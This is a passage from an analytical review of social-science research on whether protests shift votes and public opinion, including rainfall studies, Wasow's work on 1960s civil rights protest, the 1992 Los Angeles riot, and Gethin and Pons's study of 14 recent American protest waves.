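Dickens uses the unit "vote share per protester", meaning the percentage-point rise in the favoured candidates' share of the vote when an extra 1 percent of the population protests. This is easy to confuse with the number of extra votes for each extra protester, which is what the Tea Party study's 12.59 measures. Larreboure and González confused the two when they described their 12.95 as remarkably similar to the 12.59. The comparable Tea Party figure is 18.81.

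The average combines two different outcomes. One study measures the Republican share of the vote, and the Women's March study measures the share won by women of either party. A movement that wants its party to win would care about the party's share, and the Women's March study found no change in the Democrats' overall share.

Dickens also tested how much publication bias could change the average. Researchers may have abandoned weather studies that found no effect, and journals may have been less interested in publishing them. So for each real study, he added an imaginary one with the same standard error and an effect of zero. The average fell to 6.43 with a standard error of 4.01, and the p-value rose to 0.11, so chance could explain the whole effect.

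This test is conservative, as Dickens intended, because it assumes one hidden null result for every published success. Nobody knows how many hidden null results there are, but the test shows that two would be enough to change the conclusion, so the evidence is fragile. Dickens nevertheless puts the chance that protests work in certain contexts at 90 percent.

I would put less weight on the average than he does, even setting aside publication bias. The Women's March study counts for about three-quarters of the average because it has the smaller standard error, but it is the weaker of the two studies. Without it, only the Tea Party study remains, and its 95 percent range of about 3 to 35 points for each extra 1 percent of the population is almost useless for predicting what another protest would do.

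Some support comes from outside the United States. *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It* (2022) used rain to study the French rallies against the far-right presidential candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002. Larger rallies reduced Le Pen's vote and abstentions, and increased the vote for his opponent, Jacques Chirac. The direction matches the Tea Party result, although the French rallies responded to an election already under way rather than starting a movement.

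The weather studies give decent evidence that a big, well-timed rally can win some votes in the places that host it, but they don't give a trustworthy estimate of how many. None of them is precise enough for a campaign to predict its gains by multiplying expected turnout by 12, whether in votes or in percentage points.

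## How did nonviolent and violent protests move votes in the 1960s?

Nonviolent protests by Black Americans in the 1960s probably won the Democratic Party some votes in presidential elections, and violent ones probably lost it some. Both findings come from a 2020 paper by the political scientist Omar Wasow in the American Political Science Review. He estimated that counties near nonviolent protests gave the Democrats 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote. He concluded that violent protests shifted white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans in 1968 and tipped the election to Richard Nixon.

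Wasow estimated the effects of both kinds of protest by comparing similar counties. For violent protests, he also used rainfall in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination as a source of chance variation in where they occurred. The evidence for the direction of both effects is stronger than the evidence for their size.

### Two surges of public concern

In December 1962, about 5 percent of Americans told pollsters that civil rights was the most important problem facing the country. By the middle of 1963, 48 percent did, and the share then fell almost as quickly as it had risen. The share naming crime, riots or disorder, which Wasow groups as "social control", stayed in single digits until the mid-1960s and reached about 41 percent in August 1967.

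Votes shifted too. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate in 1964, promised law and order and lost heavily to Lyndon Johnson, but Nixon campaigned on the same theme in 1968 and won.

Neither surge began in the run-up to a presidential election, so presidential campaigns don't easily explain them, even though many political scientists think politicians lead public opinion. In the Niskanen Center's *Racial Protest, Violence, and Backlash* (2020), a podcast interview, Wasow recalls that he first took the ups and downs in concern about crime and riots for noise. Then he compared the polls with the monthly number of arrests at violent protests and saw that concern and arrests both rose in the summer and fell in the winter. He says white racism was certainly an important factor, but nobody thinks of racism as seasonal.

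### What counted as a violent protest

Wasow took nonviolent protests from the Dynamics of Collective Action dataset, whose compilers hand-coded events from the New York Times index. For violent protests, he also used a 1986 list of Black-led protests that turned violent between 1964 and 1971. The list covers those with at least 30 participants that caused detectable injury or property damage. Wasow added the 1971 Attica prison uprising. More than 750 protests turned violent over the period.

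Wasow classifies protests by what the protesters did. The March 1965 protest in Selma, Alabama, counts as nonviolent because the marchers were peaceful, even though police beat them. A protest counts as violent if protesters threw bricks at police who held back, or if both sides fought. Wasow concedes that no clear line separates the two categories. Police and white civilians attacked people at many nonviolent protests, and many events that ended in a riot began peacefully. The 1986 list separates them even less clearly, because its threshold is based on injuries and damage, regardless of who caused them.

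A county counted as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election. The protest needed at least 10 participants, or 10 arrests for events on the 1986 list. Wasow chose 100 miles as roughly the distance within which local media might cover an event. Philadelphia's papers, for instance, could reasonably have reported on unrest in Newark, about 85 miles away.

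Exposure was therefore recorded as yes or no, so a sit-in by a dozen students counted as much as the March on Washington. As a result, the study cannot be used to calculate votes per protester. It also leaves out protests the Times did not cover, so its results for nonviolent protest apply only to protests that made the news.

### From the street to the front page

In Wasow's theory of agenda seeding, activists push an issue into the news, and their tactics influence whether journalists cover it sympathetically. Almost nobody sees a protest in person, so most of its effect on distant voters has to come through the media. Civil rights organisers therefore often held protests in the morning so that the footage could reach New York in time for the evening news, and they chose Selma partly because it was near television stations in Montgomery.

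To test the first step, Wasow collected about 275,000 front-page headlines from 1960 to 1972. He left out the New York Times because his protest data came from it. He used Granger causality tests, which check whether yesterday's value of one variable improves a forecast of another beyond what the second variable's own past predicts. Nonviolent protests predicted headlines about civil rights the next day, and violent protests predicted headlines about riots.

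Speeches in Congress followed the same pattern. Wasow searched about 400,000 pages of the Congressional Record for phrases such as "civil rights" and "riot", and found that nonviolent protests predicted talk of civil rights while violent protests predicted talk of riots. In most years from 1964 onwards, a burst of speeches about riots followed a burst of violent protest. Influence also ran the other way, since speeches and news coverage helped to forecast the other trends.

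As a placebo test, he checked whether nonviolent protests predicted talk of riots and whether violent protests predicted talk of civil rights. Of the 18 tests, 17 showed no statistically significant relationship.

Protesters' tactics also affected how journalists wrote about them. Wasow took a random sample of 500 Black-led protests and found 3,213 newspaper articles about them. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles on nonviolent protests, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles on violent ones. Stores at nonviolent protests were often the target of a boycott or a sit-in, while 77 percent of the articles that mentioned a store at a violent protest also mentioned a riot.

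Police conduct affected the amount of newspaper coverage more than its tone. Newspapers wrote more when officers attacked peaceful protesters, and still used the language of rights, but they wrote about riots when protesters attacked restrained officers. In Albany, Georgia, in 1962, the police chief deliberately restrained his officers. After some people threw bricks and bottles at the police, the Times wrote of "2,000 angry Negroes" on its front page. King and other leaders called off further protests and declared a day of penance.

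Editors found peaceful protests dull when there was no conflict. Wasow explains to Gupta (2020), in *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism today*, that organisers therefore picked Birmingham and Selma, where the police chiefs were likely to react brutally in front of cameras.

The evidence is weaker for the last two steps, from headlines to opinion and from opinion to votes. Nonviolent protest predicted later concern about civil rights in the polls, but violent protest didn't significantly predict concern about social control. Wasow suggests that the polls may have been too infrequent to show a link, and no poll covered the question between January and July 1968. He also had no measure of local news for each county, so he couldn't check whether votes moved most where newspapers covered the protests most.

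Granger tests also can't rule out a common cause. King's assassination led to both riots and headlines, and a civil rights bill can prompt marches and news coverage in the same week.

### Counties near nonviolent protests

Wasow compared each county's votes in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972 to see whether it voted more Democratic after nonviolent protests nearby. This rules out permanent differences between counties as an explanation. He also adjusted for factors that changed over time, including income, unemployment, education and the county's previous Democratic vote.

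He repeated the analysis on matched counties, which were alike in total population, in their Black, foreign-born and urban shares, and in whether they were in the Deep South. He also ran it on counties that were at least 90 percent white, because the vote total there is close to the white vote, which county totals don't show directly. In these comparisons, exposure to nonviolent protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 points.

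None of this fully rules out the possibility that people protested where opinion was already moving. A town that was becoming more liberal in the early 1960s might well have produced both a sit-in and extra votes for Johnson, and matching on population and race doesn't account for that. In parts of the South the bias probably ran the other way, because organisers chose hostile places.

National swings are another big difficulty. The Democrats won 61 percent of the vote in 1964 and 43 percent in 1968. Nonviolent protest peaked before the first of these elections and violent protest before the second. Suppose a county had nonviolent protests nearby before 1964 but none before 1968, and the protests had no effect. If the county followed the national trend, its Democratic vote share would still fall by about 18 points. An analysis that compares the county with itself over time could mistake some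 of that fall for the effect of losing the protests.

Researchers usually account for a nationwide swing by adding a term for each election. Wasow's published equation has a term for each county but none for each election. His adjustments for the previous vote and for changing county characteristics should account for part of the swing, but we have no reason to expect them to account for all of it. Goldwater's victories in the Deep South, where civil rights protests had been common, would pull the estimate down.

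National swings can distort estimates that compare counties across elections. When Wasow followed counties across the three elections, exposure to violent protest lowered the Democratic share by 2.2 to 5.4 points. When he compared counties within the 1968 election alone, which removes the effect of a national swing, the fall was only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The two analyses cover different sets of protests, so the swing may not explain the whole gap. The estimate for nonviolent protest is plausible and fits the evidence from headlines and polls, but it is less secure because it has no similar single-election check.

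### The rain of April 1968

A gunman killed Martin Luther King Jr. in Memphis on 4 April 1968. Violent protests followed in 137 places, about 95 percent of them within a week. The date of the killing was unrelated to local politics, and April was outside the usual season for riots.

Rain affected where people gathered. Wasow averaged the rainfall at weather stations within 50 miles of each county's centre and used the average to predict whether there was a violent protest within 100 miles. He then estimated how that predicted exposure changed the Democratic vote in November in counties at least 90 percent white.

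| Comparison | Fall in Democratic share near violent protests |
|---|---|
| The same counties in 1964, 1968 and 1972 | 2.2–5.4 points |
| Different counties in 1968, without rain | 1.6–1.8 points |
| Different counties in 1968, using rain | 5.6–7.9 points |

The range of 1.5 to 7.9 points that people quote for 1968 covers the last two rows. It comes from two methods that disagree by a factor of three or more, so it isn't a margin of error around a middle value of 4 or 5 points. Wasow measured how much support the Democrats lost among white voters in counties near the protests, but the Stanford Social Innovation Review reported the range as the percentage of voters whom violent protests swayed to Nixon. Some of the votes the Democrats lost may have gone to George Wallace, the segregationist third-party candidate.

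Wasow told Gupta that if rain predicts the vote, protest is the only plausible link between them. Rain might have changed other things, as it might in any study of this kind, but a wet week in April is unlikely to have changed support for the Democrats in November for reasons unrelated to protest.

Regional politics is a more serious alternative explanation, since rainy parts of the country might have been moving away from the Democrats anyway. Wasow tested this using rainfall from 1–3 April, before the assassination, and from 11–30 April, when only about 5 percent of the protests took place. Neither had a statistically significant relationship with the vote.

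That helps, but two fake dates are few compared with the 627 in the Tea Party study and about 500 in the Earth Day study. The method is also too imprecise for a null result on the fake dates to be very reassuring. The 5.6-point estimate could be significant at the 5 percent level with a standard error as high as 2.8 points, which would give a 95 percent confidence interval from almost nothing to about 11 points.

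A few cities may also drive the result. Counties within 100 miles of a riot count as exposed, so one riot in Chicago exposes counties in four states at once. Although the analysis covers a great many counties, which ones were exposed depended on the weather over far fewer cities. Wasow's models that allow neighbouring counties to move together help with this in the three-election analysis, but the problem matters most for the rain estimate.

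The rain may also have been measured far from the riot. A county's rainfall comes from stations within 50 miles, but the protest might be 100 miles away, so rainfall in a farming county reflects the weather in the city only because storms are wide. The estimate would be much more convincing if it passed two further checks, dropping one metropolitan area at a time and repeating the analysis with rainfall from several hundred other weeks.

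The estimates with and without rain could both be valid if the protests that bad weather would have prevented reduced the Democratic vote more than the rest did. It is just as possible that the rain-based estimate reflects a regional trend. The smaller figure of a little under 2 points is safer, and Wasow used a number close to it to calculate how violence affected the election.

### Would Humphrey have won?

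Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic candidate in 1968, was Johnson's vice-president and the lead author of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times as if King had lived and the 137 violent protests had never happened. In every county near one of those protests, he raised Humphrey's share of the vote by about 1.96 points and lowered Nixon's by the same amount.

Humphrey won 7,519 of the 10,000 simulations and gained about 763,000 votes on average. In the most common outcome he took five states that Nixon had really won, which gave him 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed. The official returns show how close those states were:

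| State | Electoral votes | Nixon's lead over Humphrey |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 12 | 1.1 points |
| New Jersey | 17 | 2.1 points |
| Ohio | 26 | 2.3 points |
| Illinois | 26 | 2.9 points |
| Delaware | 3 | 3.5 points |

If every county in a state was near a protest, moving 1.96 percent of its voters from Nixon to Humphrey closes the gap by twice as much, or 3.9 points, enough for Humphrey to win all five states. But if the voters whom the riots drove away had gone to Wallace, returning them to Humphrey would close the gap by only 1.96 points. Of the five states, he would have won only Missouri, and Nixon would still have been president.

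Wasow argues that Wallace's supporters in the Deep South were unlikely to have switched to Humphrey, and that none of the five states is Southern. He is right about the Deep South, but this doesn't show how disillusioned Democrats in Ohio or New Jersey voted, since Wallace was on the ballot there too and took a harder line on law and order than Nixon.

The size of the effect matters just as much. If it had been 1.4 points instead of 1.96, Illinois and Delaware would have stayed with Nixon even if every vote the Democrats lost had gone to him. No candidate would then have had an electoral majority, and the House would have chosen the president.

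The 75 percent assumes that the average effect was 1.96 points, with only a small random variation around it (a standard deviation of 0.25 points), so it is not the probability that violence cost Humphrey the election. The simulated gain has a 95 percent range of about 725,000 to 802,000 votes, or 5 percent either side. If the average effect had varied by that much from one simulation to the next, the range would have been about 25 percent either side, so the variation must have mostly cancelled out between counties. The simulation leaves out the larger uncertainty about whether 1.96 is right.

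It is also hard to know how else the election would have differed if King had lived. He might have influenced it himself, and a calmer spring could have changed the contest for the nomination, which Humphrey hadn't yet entered in early April. But the simulation may understate the electoral damage, because it assumes that pictures of burning neighbourhoods affected nobody who lived more than 100 miles away.

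The 1968 election was so close that many things could have changed the result, and the April protests may well have been one of them. Wasow's evidence makes that plausible, but it falls well short of showing that Humphrey would probably have won without them.

### Los Angeles, 1992

A study of a later riot found evidence of the opposite effect. On 29 April 1992 a jury acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. In the Los Angeles riot that followed, 54 people died and more than 11,000 were arrested. About a month later, Californians voted in a primary election that included ballot measures to fund public schools and universities.

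The political scientists Enos, Kaufman and Sands saw that voters had decided on a similar pair of measures in June 1990. They reasoned that people associated public schools with Black residents and other minorities in the inner city, so spending on them could look like an answer to the rioters' grievances, whereas university spending would not. Their measure was a difference-in-differences:

shift = (change in support for schools) − (change in support for universities)

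Subtracting the second change removes the effect of any general shift in mood about education or taxes. Support for school spending rose by 4.9 points on this measure (95 percent range 3.7 to 6.1) across 1,676 precincts in the Los Angeles basin, within about 30 kilometres of where the riot began. The rise was 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters, although these two figures come from a statistical model because ballots are secret.

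The shift was largest near the riot and shrank with distance. It was close to zero in San Diego, San Francisco and Alameda counties, where people had watched the same beating and trial on television. *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire* (2018), the authors' summary in The Monkey Cage, emphasizes this contrast.

New voters seem to explain much of it. An average of 3,614 people a week registered to vote in the basin in the 20 weeks before the riot, and 24,587 registered in the week after it. Some of them had presumably meant to register earlier and couldn't, because the riot fell just before the deadline, which officials extended by four days. But the surge was also unusually large compared with other years, and the new registrants were more likely to be Black and to join the Democrats. In a 2005 voter file, people who had registered shortly after the riot were voting as regularly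 as those who had registered shortly before it.

A survey already under way when the riot broke out found no change in Black residents' support for education spending. That also suggests the riot brought in voters more than it changed people's views. The sample of white residents was too small and uneven for a similar comparison.

The study compares only two elections, so the researchers couldn't check whether school and university funding had been following the same trend beforehand. They also can't completely separate the effects of the riot from those of the verdict, and Los Angeles is a single case.

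Support shifted by only 0.3 points across Los Angeles County as a whole, compared with 4.9 in the basin. If the two figures are comparable, support must have fallen in the rest of the county, which includes the San Fernando Valley and the desert towns. If the basin cast half of the county's votes, the fall elsewhere would have been about 4.3 points. The riot could have raised support nearby while lowering it on the other side of the Santa Monica Mountains.

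### Does violent protest cost votes?

The Los Angeles result conflicts with Wasow's less than it seems to, because the two studies looked at different voters and different votes. Wasow estimated how protests affected the presidential votes of white people up to 100 miles away, and his rain analysis left out every county that was less than 90 percent white, which excluded most of the places where the riots happened. Enos and his colleagues measured how people near a riot, many of them Black, voted on school spending. A riot could lead thousands of sympathetic people in the city to register to vote and still reduce support in the suburbs.

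Another explanation Enos and his colleagues suggest is that one riot might draw sympathy while a series of them provokes a backlash. They also argue that earlier research may have reversed cause and effect. If people riot in places where the majority is already turning against them, those places will vote more conservatively afterwards even if the riot made no difference. Wasow's use of rain was meant to address this problem. Enos praised the study in the Stanford Social Innovation Review as one of the first to try to identify the causal effect of the whole period of unrest on politics.

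Enos also warned against applying the result to the present. The riots of the 1960s came when racial tension was near its peak, as many people moved between cities and suburbs and segregation grew. They were also far more destructive than any in recent years. Wasow largely accepts this. He writes that fewer violent protests might have had different effects or none, and that his theory may apply better to movements for equality than to right-wing movements.

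Wasow also points to Nixon's position in 1968. In a national survey that year, white respondents most often placed him in the middle of a scale that ran from solving poverty to putting down unrest with full force, between Humphrey and Wallace. Voters who disliked both the riots and the segregationists could vote for him. In 2020, Wasow thought President Trump's language made him look more like Wallace than Nixon, so the same appeal might not work.

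Some critics complained that the research puts too much responsibility on protesters for what white voters did. Wasow replied to Gupta that focusing only on white moderates would deny the protesters any power of their own. He wanted to know how people with little power could use it best.

A harder objection is that violence seems to have helped pass the Fair Housing Act, which President Johnson signed on 11 April 1968, a week after King's death and during the unrest. Wasow told the Niskanen Center that the violence may well have created urgency, but that nobody can separate its effect from that of sympathy for King, and that the same act included a measure against rioting. He adds that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 both passed after long nonviolent campaigns. In an interview quoted in Princeton University's *How Violent Protests Change Politics* (2020), he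 said that nonviolent protest achieved many of the same results "without splintering the Democratic coalition".

The racial justice protests of 2020 partly tested whether the pattern still holds. Wasow cites an estimate that 93 percent of them were nonviolent, though the media gave far more attention to the rest. When Klein Teeselink and Melios did not use rainfall to isolate the effect of protest, they found a Democratic gain that year close to Wasow's figure for nonviolent protest in the 1960s. Both estimates may reflect where people chose to protest.

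## Do most protests change public opinion?

Most of the large American protests of recent years probably changed public opinion by less than one percentage point, if at all. Gethin and Pons reached this conclusion by studying 14 waves of protest. The waves set off bursts of tweets and Google searches, but only the protests after George Floyd's death in 2020 coincided with a clear change in views and voting plans.

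Studying many protest waves matters because researchers have concentrated on a few. Black Lives Matter dominates recent American research on protest, yet Gethin and Pons calculate that it accounted for about 23 percent of protests and 13 percent of participants between 2017 and 2022.

### Fourteen waves from 110,000 events

The Crowd Counting Consortium had already linked about 30,000 of the 110,000 gatherings in its records to larger events, such as the 2017 Women's March. Gethin and Pons sorted the other 80,000 by hand, using short descriptions of what the protesters wanted. They could assign 84 percent of all the gatherings to one of eight topics.

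They then plotted the number of protests and protesters on each topic month by month, and counted a large, sudden jump as the start of a wave. They kept the 14 waves for which surveys had asked about the same topic. The April 2024 draft gives these totals for the two weeks after each wave began:

| Wave | Start | Protests | Counted participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Women's March | January 2017 | 686 | 4,210,000 |
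| March for Our Lives (gun control) | March 2018 | 5,395 | 3,200,000 |
| Second Women's March | January 2018 | 461 | 2,260,000 |
| George Floyd protests | May 2020 | 5,392 | 1,970,000 |
| March for Science | April 2017 | 497 | 797,000 |
| Climate Strike | September 2019 | 1,420 | 430,000 |
| Third Women's March | January 2020 | 309 | 350,000 |
| Against the ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries | January 2017 | 316 | 241,000 |
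| Lights for Liberty (immigration) | July 2019 | 756 | 116,000 |
| For the impeachment of President Trump | December 2019 | 644 | 87,000 |
| Families Belong Together (immigration) | June 2018 | 282 | 44,000 |
| In defence of the Mueller investigation into Trump's campaign and Russia | November 2018 | 898 | 33,000 |
| Fourth Women's March | October 2020 | 428 | 26,000 |
| Against war with Iran | January 2020 | 485 | 12,000 |

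The participant totals are too low because more than half of the events have no crowd estimate, and Gethin and Pons had to count those as zero. The draft's table also has at least one mistake, since it lists 282 Families Belong Together protests in 599 counties, which is impossible.

Their data on attention include about 400,000 tweets that gave a location. Their daily opinion survey, Nationscape, interviewed nearly 500,000 people but covers only five of the waves. The Cooperative Election Study covers ten waves and interviews at least 20,000 people a year. The Gallup poll interviews only about 1,000 people a month.

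They used these data to compare the whole country before and after each wave. They then repeated the comparison for the planned waves only (the March for Science, the Climate Strike and the four Women's Marches). Finally, they used difference-in-differences to compare counties that had at least one protest with counties that had none, allowing for the counties' different trends.

The revised paper keeps the 14 waves and combines national and county comparisons in the same way. Besides the evidence on laws, it adds official election results, whereas the draft relied on polls of how people planned to vote.

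### A burst of attention

Across all 14 waves, tweets about the protesters' issue rose nationally by 0.88 standard deviations (standard error 0.06), and Google searches rose by 1.66 (0.12). In the planned waves, tweets rose by 0.57 and searches by 0.67. Tweets returned to their earlier level about ten days after a wave began, and searches faded within about two weeks.

Ten of the 14 waves had a statistically significant effect on tweets, but only five significantly affected the share of people in the Gallup poll who named the protesters' issue among the country's top problems. On average, that share rose for several months after a wave began. For the planned waves, the average change over six months was 0.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.2. Counties with protests showed no significant change compared with counties without them.

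The marches prompted people to look up information, but most had stopped doing so two weeks later. The attention may still have helped, since a group can use two weeks in the news to recruit members or raise money, and Gethin and Pons did not measure either.

### How close to zero the effects were

This table shows the draft's results from the Nationscape survey, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

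| Outcome | Country, all waves | Country, planned waves | Counties with protests against counties without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an opinion on the protesters' issue | +0.7 (0.2) | +0.3 (0.2) | −0.1 (0.3) |
| Gives the liberal answer on it | +0.8 (0.2) | −0.2 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.2) |
| Would consider voting for Trump | −0.1 (0.3) | +0.6 (0.4) | +0.1 (0.4) |
| Intends to vote | −0.2 (0.2) | −0.8 (0.3) | −0.3 (0.3) |

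The county comparison has much smaller margins of error than an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, which can be off by 3 points in either direction. Its 95 percent range for the change in liberal answers is about −0.4 to +0.4 points. If half the residents of a county agreed with the protesters beforehand, that range means between 49.6 and 50.4 percent agreed after the average wave. For Trump support, the range is −0.7 to +0.9 points.

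These ranges rule out effects as large as some famous ones. Wasow estimated that nonviolent protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic vote share by at least 1.6 points. If the average recent wave had cut support for Trump by that much in the counties with protests, the estimate in the table would almost certainly have shown it. But the ranges don't rule out an effect of half a point, and Biden won Georgia and Arizona in 2020 by less than that.

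Two results in the table could mislead readers. The 0.8-point increase in liberal answers across all the waves comes almost entirely from the Floyd protests. The planned waves seem to have lowered people's intention to vote by 0.8 points, and the draft also reports a slight rise in approval of Trump after them. This might be backlash, but the pattern appears after only some of the waves and disappears in the county comparison. Even planned marches can coincide with other news. The third Women's March took place as Trump's first impeachment trial was starting in the Senate, and the trial could easily have rallied his supporters. In their revised version, Gethin and Pons conclude that protests generally cause no backlash unless they turn violent.

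The county comparison records only whether a protest took place, so it treats a vigil of 30 people and a march of 100,000 alike, which could hide the effect of the big marches. Replacing this yes-or-no measure with protesters as a share of the population made almost no difference. Counties with unusually high turnout gave liberal answers 0.1 points less often, a statistically significant difference but too small to matter.

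Opinion might also take longer than a few months to move. Gethin and Pons used the Cooperative Election Study to follow the same questions for longer for four of the waves, including the first Women's March and the March for Our Lives. Three years after these waves began, they could still rule out a change of more than 1 point in the counties that had held protests.

Some evidence from elsewhere is more favourable to protesters. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), published by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate activism, cites a German study that found a small rise in concern about the climate in the 14 days after protests. This is compatible with Gethin and Pons, who found a similar burst of attention, and it does not show that the concern lasted until an election. The American Climate Strike of 2019 had no effect in the county comparison. Nationally, answers to one survey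 question on the environment changed after the strike, but the analysis covered 25 questions, and about one would change by chance.

### The summer of 2020

After the Floyd protests began, the share of Americans giving liberal answers on racial issues rose by 4 points. The share planning to vote for Trump fell by 2 to 3 points, and more people said they would vote. No other protest wave had consistent effects on several outcomes.

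Size alone does not explain why this wave changed public opinion when no other did. By crowd counts it was only the fourth largest, behind two Women's Marches and the March for Our Lives, none of which changed views. The March for Our Lives also had almost exactly the same number of separate protests as this wave.

This argument is a little weaker than it looks because the crowd counts may badly understate the size of the Floyd protests. If half the events had no estimate and were as large on average as the others, the true total would be about 4 million, roughly the same as the first Women's March. Estimates from polls that asked people whether they had taken part are far higher, at 15 to 26 million, though people tend to over-report taking part. The Floyd protests also reached 1,381 counties, more than any other wave. The counts show that a few million marchers do not reliably change opinion,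 but they don't rule out that 15 million do.

In their 2024 draft, Gethin and Pons suggested that the Floyd protests were an exception because of their exceptional media coverage. In the revised version, they propose instead that "transgressive" protest, which breaks the accepted rules for demonstrations, has more impact than a march that stays within them. With only one exception among 14 protest waves, the data can't show which explanation is right. The Floyd protests were more disruptive than the others and had more coverage, but they also took place during a pandemic and five months before a presidential election, and they followed a killing that millions of people had watched on video.

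Gethin and Pons were also more cautious about cause in the draft than in the revision. In the draft, they wrote that they could not rule out that Floyd's death and its coverage drove the change, whereas in the revision they state that the protests increased support for the Democrats. Their caution in the draft came from comparing counties. Liberal views on race rose 1 to 2 points more in counties with Floyd protests, but only in one of the two surveys, and the difference disappeared once they allowed for counties' different trends.

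Reny and Newman (2021), in *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, studied the same weeks in more detail. They used Nationscape's interviews with 378,507 people from July 2019 to September 2020 and looked for a sudden change in opinion at 28 May 2020, three days after Floyd's death, when the video was public and protests had spread across the country. They fitted one trend to the days just before that date and another to the days just after it, then measured the gap between the two trends at that date. This method is called a regression discontinuity in time.

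Unfavourable views of the police rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale. This is a large change, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving one step, for example from "somewhat favourable" to "somewhat unfavourable". Belief that Black Americans face discrimination rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. As a placebo test, Reny and Newman checked views of groups and people unrelated to policing, including Evangelicals, socialists and Barack Obama, and found little change.

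The jump in unfavourable views of the police was nearly identical in counties with no protests and counties with more than two. Whatever changed opinion probably reached people through the media, because those who paid no attention to politics, or who followed no news at all, showed no significant change.

This could mean that the protests worked nationally, through television and phones, or that the video of the killing would have had the same effect without any protests. To separate the two, Reny and Newman looked at 15 other police killings of unarmed Black people that happened during the survey without setting off nationwide protests. Views of the police barely moved after any of these killings. Reny and Newman take this as a sign that protest is an important part of how a killing changes opinion.

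The comparison suggests that a killing alone is not enough, but those 15 cases also had little national news coverage. To isolate the effect of the protests, a researcher would need a killing that drew national coverage but no protests, and such a case may not exist.

Reny and Newman also found that almost all the change in opinion was among strong Democrats and people who already scored low on measures of racial prejudice. Opinions among strong Republicans and people who scored high on prejudice either did not change or shifted slightly and briefly. White respondents' views moved back towards their earlier levels, while the change among Black, Latino and Asian respondents lasted longer. The protests, or the killing, therefore made already sympathetic people more sympathetic and widened the gap between the parties.

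This agrees closely with Gethin and Pons, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both pairs of researchers relied heavily on the same survey.

### Two effects that cancel out

A protest might affect different neighbourhoods within the same county in opposite ways. Lo Faso (2026), in *Where Do Protests Win or Lose Votes?*, tested this for the Floyd protests by combining the locations of 7,920 events with mobile phone data showing where participants lived. He compared small neighbourhoods within the same zip code, which removes many of the differences between places that protest and places that don't.

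Neighbourhoods close to protest sites moved towards the Republicans between 2016 and 2020, while neighbourhoods where participants lived moved towards the Democrats. The backlash weakened with distance and seemed larger near violent protests. The Democratic gain came mostly from people who took part in nonviolent protests. Lo Faso also followed the same neighbourhoods from 2012 to 2024 and found no sign that they had been diverging before the protests.

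Across the metropolitan areas in the study, taking part in a protest moved about 137,000 votes towards the Democrats, and living within three kilometres of a protest site moved about 87,000 away from them. When Lo Faso adds the effect on people who lived farther away, the total is indistinguishable from zero.

That helps explain why a county comparison might find little, though it conflicts with Klein Teeselink and Melios's estimate that the protests gained the Democrats more than a point in the counties that held them. It also leaves out any change that everyone in a zip code shared, and most of the change in opinion in the summer of 2020 seems to have been of that kind.

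### Why the Tea Party result is so different

The Tea Party study attributes millions of votes to a day of rallies with about 440,000 participants. The 2019 Climate Strike drew about as many people but had no detectable effect on voting plans.

A rough calculation shows how far apart they are. The five waves in the Nationscape survey averaged about 573,000 counted participants, or 0.17 percent of the population. The Tea Party study's estimate, in the form Dickens uses, is 18.81 points of vote share for each 1 percent of the population that protests:

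0.17 × 18.81 = 3.2 points

Gethin and Pons can rule out a fall in Trump support of more than about 0.7 points in counties with protests. The comparison is crude because one measure is whether people would consider voting for Trump and the other is a share of votes cast. But correcting the undercounted crowds would widen the gap. At the low end of the Tea Party range, about 3.4 points for each 1 percent, the expected effect drops to 0.6 points, which Gethin and Pons can't rule out. So the two studies are compatible only if the Tea Party effect was near the bottom of its range or the Tea Party was unusual in some way.

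The literature is likely to overrepresent unusual cases, because researchers study movements that became famous, and movements often become famous because something changed. *Protest movements*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found five studies of voting, and all five reported a positive result in at least some cases. Its reviewers acknowledged some publication bias in the comments. Gethin and Pons provide the best test of this explanation so far, because they chose waves of protest by the number of protests rather than by what followed. Only one of their 14 waves had a clear effect, and it was the one that other researchers had already studied most. Their list includes only sudden, large waves, so the average small rally has probably had even less effect.

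All 14 waves also had liberal aims, while the Tea Party was conservative. About 14 percent of the protests in the records were conservative, but Gethin and Pons identified no conservative wave, so they could not test whether a movement's politics affects its impact. Other studies suggest that politics isn't the main reason the results differ, because the nonviolent civil rights protests and the French rallies against Le Pen seem to have gained votes for the left or the centre.

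The timing of the 14 waves in the sample may matter more. All of them began while Trump was president, when most Americans had already made up their minds about him. The Tea Party's votes came in a midterm election, when only about four in ten eligible people voted, compared with roughly two in three in 2020. A movement that gains mainly by getting its own supporters to the polls has more room to do so in a midterm. No study has tested this by comparing similar protests before midterm and presidential elections.

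Defenders of protest often object that the null results come from county comparisons, which miss national effects. Such comparisons could hide a real effect, but the Tea Party study also compares counties, so the objection can't explain why one study found a large local effect and the other found none. The national comparison for the planned waves is a partial test, and it found no gain in liberal opinion. In the draft, though, that result depends on three waves: the Climate Strike and the last two Women's Marches, which were much smaller than the first Women's March. It also tests for sudden changes, and neither comparison would detect a gradual shift in opinion over ten years.

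The last explanation is that a movement's first rally matters more than later ones, because it brings together the people who go on to found local groups. If so, the Tea Party rallies of 2009 should have had more effect than the Women's March of January 2020, which was far from the movement's first. The draft has little evidence on this, because its voting data begin in July 2019, after the first Women's March and the March for Our Lives.

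According to Lo Faso, the revision found that only the Floyd protests, out of the 14 waves, moved votes, so neither of those two very large first marches had a detectable effect. That counts against the idea that first rallies generally win elections. A first rally might still matter if the people who meet there build lasting local organisations. Nobody has yet tested this directly, for example by counting the local groups each wave left behind and checking whether votes moved more where there were more groups.

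## Does disruption win or lose support?

Disruptive protest, such as blocking a road or stopping a tennis match, usually makes the protesters less popular and their issue more prominent. Its effect on support for their cause seems to be small, and researchers disagree about whether it helps or hurts.

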